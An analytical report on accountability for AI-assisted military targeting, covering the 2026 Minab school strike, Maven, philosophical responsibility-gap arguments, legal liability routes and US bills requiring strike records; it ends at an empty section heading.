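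Even basic facts about US strikes in Somalia have come out slowly. The day after a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child, its first confirmed civilian casualties in the country (The Intercept, 2019). The Pentagon's investigation acknowledged both deaths but found that the unit had followed standard procedures. The public could not read the report until The Intercept (2023) published a copy. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025, though it has counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 (DeCamp, 2026).

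### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and records at least 95 wounded.

Other totals are still in circulation. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In April the county prosecutor revised an earlier figure of 168 deaths to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars looked for independent sources for each name instead of relying on the official list alone, and reconstructed family trees to group siblings and link children to parents who also died. Its figure is therefore the best available minimum, and Airwars reached it from public sources without access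 to military records.

The United States has been much less forthcoming about its own part. According to Airwars, by June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Two weeks later, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) noted that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement.

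Within two weeks of the strike, on 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The newspaper also verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school.

#### What the military's databases contained

The school was once inside the base. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis that found a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth images as early as 2017. So anyone who checked a recent image to find out whether the building was still part of the base had a good chance of seeing that it was not.

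One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a software tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The database continued to list the building as a naval facility for nearly seven more years.

The database contained warnings about its own age. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and approved the strikes for "expediency" at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and told users to verify the intelligence again.

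If both reports are right, a commander could have learned from the alert only that the information was old, not that the building was a school. The analyst's note could have shown that it was a school, but only to someone who knew the note existed. Checking the site again, as instructed in the alert, would probably have exposed the error even without the note. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one given what reporters later found in commercial satellite images.

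#### The investigation

The US military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts had finished the first two stages within a week, and that these indicated US responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

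A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the case needed an independent investigation led by an officer from outside Central Command, and that this replaced the third stage. This explanation has some merit, because the agency that maintained part of the intelligence should not judge it. But the third stage does not assign fault, and one of Cohen's sources said both could have run at the same time. The investigation's independence was also limited, because the investigating officer submitted the findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters that had run the campaign. The command then restricted access to the findings and interviews to a few officers. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

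In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report", and suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. In October Bloomberg said the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be released after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

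The secrecy may also have hurt military operations. Cohen's sources said commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

#### Whether AI had a part

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to US officials, Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons throughout the campaign. Maven contributed to almost all of 13,500 strikes, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The school could still have reached the strike list without any help from AI, because the building had been in the target database for years, so Maven's wide use does not establish that it nominated the school.

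Leaked accounts of the Iran school strike differ on whether AI contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and called the early speculation about AI wrong. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline presents AI as the cause rather than one of several.

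These accounts can both be true. Relying too much on software is a human error, and software that works correctly can still produce a wrong list of targets from an outdated database. It has not been made public which of these happened at Minab. Amnesty International USA noted that even the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was using with Maven, said he did not know whether or how Claude had helped to select targets in Iran.

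| Claim about Minab | Standing |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Reported finding of the preliminary inquiry, with strong public evidence; no formal US acceptance of blame reported |
| The target data were years out of date | Reported by several outlets from officials, and consistent with satellite images |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Reported by CNN from three unnamed sources |
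| An analyst had noted the change in 2019 | Reported by the Los Angeles Times |
| AI supported the wider campaign | Stated by US officials |
| Overreliance on AI contributed | Reported by Bloomberg from an unreleased review |
| Software nominated, ranked or summarised this target | Not established |

A good authorisation record would answer the question in the last row within minutes. It would also show whether the alert appeared on the approver's screen or only on the screen of someone who prepared the file. The investigators may already have all of this information.

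### Missing, unused and withheld records

The cases are easier to compare if failures to record something are kept apart from failures to use or release what was there.

| Case | Missing or wrong in the record | On record but not used in time | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | What the captain heard | The airliner's climb | The ship's position in Iranian waters, until 1992 |
| Kunduz | Live video at headquarters | The hospital's entry on the no-strike list | Parts of the investigation |
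| US casualty files | Some strikes, or their correct details | Credible new information from outside | The assessments, until Khan sued |
| Barisha, Syria | Unknown | Unknown | Maven's role, until 2026, and the second review |
| Somalia | Possibly which strikes used AI | Unknown | The number of strikes that used AI |
| Minab | Unknown | The 2019 note and the alerts about old data | The investigation's findings |

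Better logs would have helped most with the ordinary strikes in the casualty files, where a wrong entry could prevent an inquiry from starting. They would also help with Maven's early years, provided that someone outside the military could see them. At Baghuz, the chat messages happened to provide some of the information that better logs would have recorded.

In the three best-known disasters, the decisive fact was already in a military system before anyone fired. More logging would have given investigators a fuller account of how people overlooked it, but would not have shown it to the person deciding whether to strike. Software could have done that at Kunduz, since comparing one set of coordinates with a no-strike list takes a fraction of a second. At Minab the software apparently did give a warning, but commanders could proceed anyway. If the system had blocked a target until someone rechecked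 it or signed a reason for not doing so, skipping the check would have taken longer and the system would have recorded who skipped it.

The tamper-evident methods could stop the Pentagon from altering the Minab file unnoticed, but no log design can stop it from withholding the file. Airwars could identify 157 of the dead from obituaries, interviews and social media posts, but no comparable public source shows who approved the strike and what was on the screen at the time.

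## From a record to a responsible person

"Accountability" can mean identifying who acted, obliging that person to explain, or imposing a consequence such as a reprimand, a trial or a payment. If the Pentagon released the Minab file and it named the officer who approved the strike, the victims' families would know who acted, but the officer might never have to answer their questions or face any consequences.

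Identification, explanation and consequence can each occur without the others. A state can compensate a family without naming anyone, and an officer can explain a mistake to a board of inquiry and keep the same job. A log helps directly with identification because it contains names and times. It helps with explanation only if whoever questions the officer has a copy to compare with the answers. It helps with consequence only if a court or a superior accepts it as evidence and acts on it. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, treats event records as the evidence that blame and public accountability require.

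### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with certain machines even a perfect record would lead to nobody who deserves the blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued as follows:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's manual tells the operator what it will do, which gives the operator control. The operator is therefore responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not.
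3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to deserve the blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift may have no defect, because systems that learn by trial and error have to make errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, which leaves society with the responsibility gap.

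*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked who should be tried for the crime.

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Otherwise, Sparrow wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin".
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyers of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they could not predict.
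3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Armed forces usually reject the third premise, replying that a commander accepts the risk of sending out the weapon, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair as weapons gain autonomy. The reply seems stronger than Sparrow allows, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack can still refuse to launch it. A record of the test results the commander saw would help show whether launching it was reckless.

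Simpson and Müller attack the first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argue that respect for the enemy does not require an individual to be responsible for every death, and that the weapons should be judged by whether they redistribute the risks of war fairly. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument is incoherent because it assumes a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that war already has a responsibility gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank commits no war crime, so in Heller's view the gap matters only if machines widen it. In reply, Bo agrees that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable.

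The full argument does not fit most of today's targeting software. Sparrow conceded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray, and some states have said they would never field weapons that keep learning while in use. Sparrow also described a fighter pilot who relies on AI to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but it is unclear how much blame the pilot deserves if the AI marks an aircraft wrongly. The commander in the warehouse example is in much the same position.

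Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear, so a gap can be partial. The commander, the engineer who set the threshold and the supplier may each deserve a little blame, but their combined blame may seem too little for the deaths of a family. Better records can show what each of them did and knew, but cannot make anyone blameworthy if nobody was at fault.

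### What each legal route requires

Lawyers can pursue a person or a state without settling this debate. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) set out the main ways to do so in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They wrote about autonomous weapons, but the same rules apply when software only makes recommendations.

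| Route | What someone must prove | Log entries that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | A person committed, ordered or assisted a serious violation, such as an attack on civilians, with the required state of mind | Approvals and release commands, warnings on the screen, changes to the target |
| Command responsibility | A superior had effective control over people who committed a crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to prevent or punish it | Reports the superior received, later orders, whether the abort channel worked, referrals for investigation |
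| State responsibility | Someone whose conduct counts as the state's broke an international obligation | Skipped checks, test results, thresholds and the age of the data, whoever was at the console |

The hardest element to prove against an individual is usually the state of mind, which treaties define differently. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that the person acted "wilfully". International tribunals have taken this to include recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) but not carelessness. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires an intentional attack, and many scholars think this excludes recklessness. If a commander sees a warning about old data, realises that the building may now be a school, and bombs it anyway, the log could support a conviction under the Protocol but not under the Statute. The United States has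 ratified neither treaty, so an American officer would ordinarily face American military law.

Many serious failures are not war crimes. International law requires commanders to take precautions, but failing to take them is not itself a war crime, although a court may treat the failure as evidence of intent. The law is also unsettled on whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing one. Delegates negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. A supervisor who lets a veto window close may therefore escape prosecution even if the log proves that they saw the mistake in time.

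As people move from attacking to supervising, Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions and on which risks a supervisor could foresee. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

Programmers are even harder to convict. A prosecutor could accuse them of assisting a crime, but the Rome Statute requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. They may also have finished their work years before the war began. A programmer who updates the targeting software during the fighting is closer to the attack, and a dated record of the update would help show this.

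### Why a log cannot show intent

Two commanders could have identical logs. Each keeps a target file open for 95 seconds, dismisses a warning that the data are old and approves the strike. One has seen the same warning on nearly every target that week and thinks it means nothing. The other knows that the building is a school and wants to destroy it. Intent depends on what each commander wanted and believed, which the logs do not record.

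Prosecutors can still infer intent from conduct, as in other trials. If the second commander had edited the target's description to remove the word "school", that would be strong evidence. Bo and colleagues also report the argument that using a weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review can help to prove intent or knowledge. If the case rests on a dismissed warning, the log must also record how often the system issued that warning, because dismissing one that appears on 900 of 1,000 targets reveals much less about a person's intent than dismissing one that appears on three.

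Lawyers disagree about whether autonomous weapons make intent harder or easier to trace. Some told Bo and colleagues that a user's settings make it easier, because the weapon carries out what the user programmed. Others expect complex code to obscure intent. The settings show the target description the user programmed, but not what the user thought would match it.

Software also complicates the question of what a commander knew. Suppose a commander knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and approves 100 of them without further checks. The commander can expect each strike to be correct, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is about 3 in 100,000. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A log could prove that the commander had seen the error rate and knew the size of the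 batch, but it is unclear whether knowing that some strikes would be mistakes is enough to convict the commander for any particular one.

### Commanders and states

Command responsibility is distinct from a commander's liability for their own orders. If Colonel Brandt approved an unlawful attack, Brandt's own conduct would be at issue. Command responsibility would concern the general above Brandt, if the general knew or should have known that officers were approving such attacks and did nothing.

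The state of mind is easier to prove here, because negligence can be enough. Some scholars argue that commanders would be negligent if they knew of an available update that made a weapon more accurate and did not install it. Useful entries would therefore include maintenance notices and complaints about earlier strikes, if they show who received them and when.

Command responsibility normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the software made the mistake and everyone using it acted in good faith, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Some scholars would treat the weapon as the subordinate, while others reply that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Oimann's *Why command responsibility may not be a solution* (2023) examines the case law on effective control to see whether a commander could have it over a machine. One proposal would require the commander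 to monitor the weapon constantly and be able to change its instructions or abort the mission. A log could show whether the communications link allowed this at the time.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also notes that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before it does harm. This is a good defence for the first mistaken strike, but it is a poor one by the tenth if staff reported the previous nine. Investigators would need the records of all ten, because a file on one strike would understate the commander's responsibility.

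A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. The claimant must show that the state breached an obligation and that the conduct is attributable to the state. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* bases attribution on the decision to authorise the system, which is an act of a state organ, so the claimant does not have to prove that the state controlled each of the machine's actions. State responsibility also covers failures that are not war crimes, such as not verifying a target. A missing name in the log matters less here than a missing test report, because the dispute may be about whether the state could have foreseen the error.

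A state can be responsible for what its forces do together. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that international humanitarian law cannot assign responsibility for unlawful acts by autonomous weapons because no single actor understands or controls them well enough. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposes going further with "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm without anyone having to prove a crime. But a payment from the treasury may do little to change the behaviour of the officers who caused the harm.

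### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and the system keeps its reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

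Certification can have the same effect. Elish notes that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, they attribute the failure to the pilot alone. If a force certifies targeting software on the condition that an officer approves every strike, every wrong nomination the officer approves may likewise count as the officer's mistake.

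Critics can reasonably object that authorisation records will make this worse, because the last click is the easiest event to record. A 2018 crash in Arizona supports their objection. A self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle, and within days the public saw footage of the safety driver looking down. Press coverage focused on the driver, and the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The footage was genuine, but it did not show the decision to switch off that braking. The proposal to film a weapon operator's hands could likewise focus attention on the operator and leave earlier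 decisions unexamined.

Some failures end differently. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed its software. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. After a strike, the order in which a force releases its records may therefore affect who is blamed as much as their content does.

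### Recording the decisions behind the click

Recording more decisions, just as precisely, answers this objection. The file on a strike should also identify who set the threshold, who approved the software for use, who supplied the data and who set the number of targets per day. Each entry should give the date, the information that person had and what they could have changed. In Brandt's case, the file would then identify whoever designed a screen that did not show the age of the building data.

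Bo's reasons for looking this far back are that the errors belong to the whole system of people and machines, and that one error often causes another. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier faults made inevitable. Brandt's approval, which relied on outdated building data, comes close to being one. Bo worries that courts will instead hold operators responsible, as happened after some accidents with aircraft and self-driving cars.

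A longer list of names can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Bo quotes Hathaway and Khan's observation that after a strike the commander can blame the intelligence while the targeting staff blame the commander, so that "everyone can persuade themselves" of their innocence. Adding an engineer, a data supplier and a procurement office gives them more people to blame. Bo and colleagues therefore want states to decide in advance who is responsible for doing what, and when. Otherwise, an investigator may know that six people handled the data but not whose job it was to check how old the data was.

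Australian defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The paper proposes registering every AI agent under the system that directs it, with narrower permissions at each step, so that investigators could trace an act to a commander even after the agent had ceased to exist. This would make it hard for anyone to claim that the software acted alone. But if the Accountable Officer had no power to change the threshold or delay the fielding, a more senior person would simply be taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

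An Australian Army officer's 2026 article in The Cove describes how commanders must answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". In the article's hypothetical strike, a partner country's analysts have studied the target's movements for 16 hours, but the commander has 90 seconds to judge their work and the legal officer has 30 seconds. The article notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard a commander must meet in this position.

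The article proposes that a second officer also approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, with a limit on how long this can delay a strike. A second signature helps only if that officer can see something the commander cannot, such as the partner's source material. Otherwise the record will name two people who could not audit the recommendation. The article also reminds commanders that they can say no. That is sound advice, and it strengthens the case for blaming a commander who approved a strike without understanding the recommendation. But blaming the commander is fair only if the force accepts refusals and records the pressure to approve.

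### Who can obtain the record

The force under investigation normally holds the evidence, and its own investigators are best placed to investigate because they can have the necessary clearances and access to the people who took part. Bo and colleagues distinguish several kinds of inquiry, including safety investigations of technical failures, administrative investigations and criminal investigations. They consider administrative investigations especially important for autonomous weapons because these can examine a faulty procedure even when nobody committed a crime. But critics have found that internal investigators favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each strike as a separate event, which makes a recurring software error easy to miss.

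Courts are more independent but often have less access to the records. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, whatever their nationality. A foreign prosecutor may therefore have the authority to try an officer but no means of obtaining the log. Outside investigators generally depend on the state that holds the evidence to share it willingly, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Defendants can also lack access. An operator on trial for a mistaken strike may need a classified copy of the screen to prove that it showed no warning, and without that copy the operator's last click may be the main evidence.

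Legislators can summon ministers, demand documents and withhold money, so they can force an explanation even when no crime has occurred. But they may have to read the documents in a closed room and be unable to tell the public what they found. A government can also delay, as the senators who demanded the Minab findings discovered. Depositing hashes with a parliament would not prevent this.

Some of this secrecy protects informants and sensors, but much of what a family wants to know is less sensitive. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and that person's reasons. Without releasing the video, a government could often disclose whether the building was the intended target, what the approver believed it was, and whether anyone had raised a doubt.

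Victims usually have the least access to the records, and they may not request a system's log because they do not know that software was involved. Maven's part in the attack that maimed Barakat in Syria, for example, stayed secret for years.

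## What laws and military policies require to be recorded

A court or parliament that obtains an armed force's files will find only what someone chose or was required to record. A statute binds the force until the legislature changes it. A defence ministry's own policy binds its staff, but the ministry can rewrite it or grant exceptions. A bill has no legal force until it passes. The American statutes in force in early December 2026 mostly concern how the Pentagon approves types of autonomous weapon. The most detailed American wording on what to record about a strike is in bills that have not become law.

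### Pentagon policy

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that its systems should be "traceable". Relevant staff should understand the technology and how its makers developed it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A targeting program that kept no record of who approved a strike could satisfy this principle if its supplier thoroughly documented the training data and tests. Those documents would still help in the warehouse example, because they should show that an engineer chose the low threshold.

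Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, creates records about each type of weapon. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the one for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an "urgent military need". These records could show an investigator who allowed a weapon into service, but would contain nothing about a particular engagement.

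President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum also requires annual reviews, which according to Basumallik and colleagues are meant to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities" of AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Neither aim requires anyone to keep a log. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the revised directive, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to current policy.

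### What Congress already requires

The last three annual defence acts require the Pentagon to tell Congress how it applies the directive. Under the fiscal 2024 act, it must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. The 2026 act also requires a written notice within 30 days of each waiver that describes the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

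Suppose the Pentagon waives the review for a new loitering munition in March, and a unit uses it 200 times by June. By the end of April the committees would know that the munition exists and why the Pentagon waived the review, but none of these provisions would give them a record of any of the 200 attacks. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than it expected. They suggest requiring a new notice in such cases, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

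The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, covering their documentation and testing, by June 2027. It must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The results could help a court decide what error rate a commander should have known about. But a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven has more than 100,000 and qualifies, but a targeting tool for a special operations unit of 200 people would not. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

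### The records clause in Kelly's bill

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, four days before Senator Schiff introduced a separate bill. Kelly's bill would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that any autonomous weapon or AI capability "maintains records of relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would have to be sufficient for someone to review, after an engagement, whether the system met the bill's main requirements, chiefly that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

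A strict reader might take "human operator" to exclude commanders, because the bill elsewhere refers to "commanders and operators". Under that reading, in the invented strike on truck T-17, the system would have to record operator Lind's release command but not Colonel Brandt's approval, which is the authorisation itself. The clause's purpose suggests that it covers commanders too, since nobody could review a commander's responsibility without a record of the commander's decision. Still, it would be safer to add commanders to the clause.

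Someone also has to decide which target data are "relevant", probably while designing the system. In Brandt's case, a designer might well have thought the age of the building data irrelevant until the missile injured two people.

All the bill's design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Oddly, this includes the requirement that the system operate consistently with US and international law, which binds the Pentagon anyway. For records, the qualifier is sometimes reasonable, because a single-use drone whose link has been jammed cannot send back its last images. It is harder to justify for a headquarters. At Project Maven's reported pace of 5,000 targets a day, keeping a gigabyte of records for each target would take five terabytes a day, which fits on one large hard disk.

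The Pentagon would largely judge what is practicable. Its director of operational testing would have to certify weapons that can attack without human supervision before forces field them. The bill does not assign anyone outside the department to check the logs.

It also does not set a retention period. A system that overwrote its log after a week might still "maintain" records, but a week would have been too short even for the preliminary inquiry into the Minab school strike, whose findings reached the press after 11 days. Federal records law would probably help, since agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the national archivist has approved. However, those schedules apply only to records that exist, so they would not help if the software never saved a copy of the screen.

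The bill also does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so an administrator could change "14 months" to "4 months" in a compliant log without detection. It gives courts, victims and allied governments no right to see the records. The defence committees would receive reports twice a year until six years after enactment. These reports would list the weapons in development or use and the steps taken to comply, but not individual strikes.

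Some of the bill's other provisions may do more for accountability than the records clause. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability or its interface "without fear of reprisal", which would give an investigator dated evidence of what the force knew. Weapons that need certification would also have to pass new tests after any significant software update. Those tests should catch a change like the one in the earlier example, where an updated drone picks the closest match when it loses track of its truck.

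### A repository for incidents

Kelly's bill would also create a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, and failures in how people and machines work together. They would also have to report cases where a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

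Read literally, those last words would cover mistakes that people caught. The bill would require a report on T-18, the water tanker that the software mistook for a rocket launcher in the invented strike, and about 100 reports from the district with the warehouse, where the low threshold produced that many wrong nominations. No staff would fill in 100 forms, so the Pentagon would have to set a limit or let the software file a report whenever an analyst rejected a nomination. Automatic reports would be valuable because they would show how often the software is wrong in real operations and preserve some of the refusals that a log of engagements leaves out.

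The Secretary would have to model the repository, as far as practicable, on aviation safety reporting. In the best-known American system, NASA removes the names of the pilots and controllers who send in reports, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. People report more honestly as a result. A military repository could show that version 4.2 of the detector often mistakes tankers for launchers, but it might not identify who approved a strike because of such a mistake. Leaving out names is reasonable as long as a separate authorisation record keeps them and people consult that record too.

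At least twice a year, the Secretary would give the defence committees a classified briefing on trends, risks and corrective action. Members of Congress would therefore hear about patterns of failure but could tell the public little about them.

### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The records clause appears in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It still applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and has no retention period, tamper-evidence rule or provision for outside access.

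The committee did remove the word "relevant", which gives designers less room to leave data out. It may also have strengthened the clause by accident. In Kelly's bill, the records must allow a review of compliance with "subsection (a)", which requires ultimate human responsibility. The committee kept the reference, but subsection (a) of its bill is a statement of policy that the Pentagon is to maximise its use of AI, with human oversight, so that operations follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Read literally, the clause would require records good enough to judge whether an operation was lawful, which is a much better test for an investigator if the drafters meant it.

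Section 1647 would apply to lethal autonomous weapons and also to AI "used in lethal targeting engagements", which includes decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The AI must support one of several listed tasks, such as validating a target, deciding to engage it or working out how to attack it. The list omits target nomination. It includes "target acquisition", but the bill defines this as locating and tracking a target that someone has already designated. The supplier of the software that searched 10,000 buildings could therefore argue that its product finishes its work before any listed task begins. The Pentagon could reply that the software's scores help staff validate targets. This seems the better reading, but the bill should make it explicit.

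One of the bill's exceptions, for "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", makes the problem worse because the Pentagon could argue that it covers Maven, which its officials call a decision-support system. A court would probably read the exception narrowly, because otherwise the section's reference to targeting AI would have almost no effect. Military lawyers who wanted to avoid the records clause could still cite the exception.

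The bill also exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. Patriot would probably qualify, so the clause might require no records from the system behind the 2003 shootdowns. The incident repository has no such exemption, so the Army could have to report a shootdown even though it was never required to keep the data that would explain it.

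Under another provision, nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of AI capabilities in a crisis or war. A commander could argue that fitting a new system with proper logs would delay its deployment. Because most strikes happen in wartime, this could be the widest exception.

The committee's repository is similar to Kelly's, but instead of classified briefings, the Pentagon would report to the defence committees each January until 2037 on how it was administering the section. Enforcement would depend heavily on the director of operational testing, who would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

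#### Names, sources and parts lists

Section 1653 of the committee's bill is stricter about identifying the people responsible. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue regulations ensuring that decisions to authorise, start or stop the use of force "are attributable to human commanders and operators". For weapons with autonomous or AI functions, a later review of any use of force must be able to identify the responsible decision-makers. The section omits the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" and expressly includes commanders. But it does not mention what those people saw or knew, so a force could comply by recording a name, an authority and a time.

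Two sections written for other purposes could fill some of the gap. Section 1650 would require suppliers of AI that summarises or produces text or images to ensure that each output cites its sources. The committee mainly wanted to expose foreign propaganda, but the rule seems to cover a language model that writes the case for bombing a warehouse. The commander, and later an investigator, could then trace the summary to its source reports, though the citations would not show what the model had left out.

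Section 1652 would require contractors to supply a detailed parts list for AI products. The list would identify each model's version, supplier and training data, and include audit trails showing who changed a component, when and why. Contractors would have to produce an updated list within 48 hours of a request. An investigator could use it to find out whether a supplier had changed the targeting software a week before a strike. The Pentagon would also have to issue guidance on protecting these lists from tampering, including by digital signing and hashing. The committee did not extend this requirement to the record of who approved an attack.

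### The House provision and the December text

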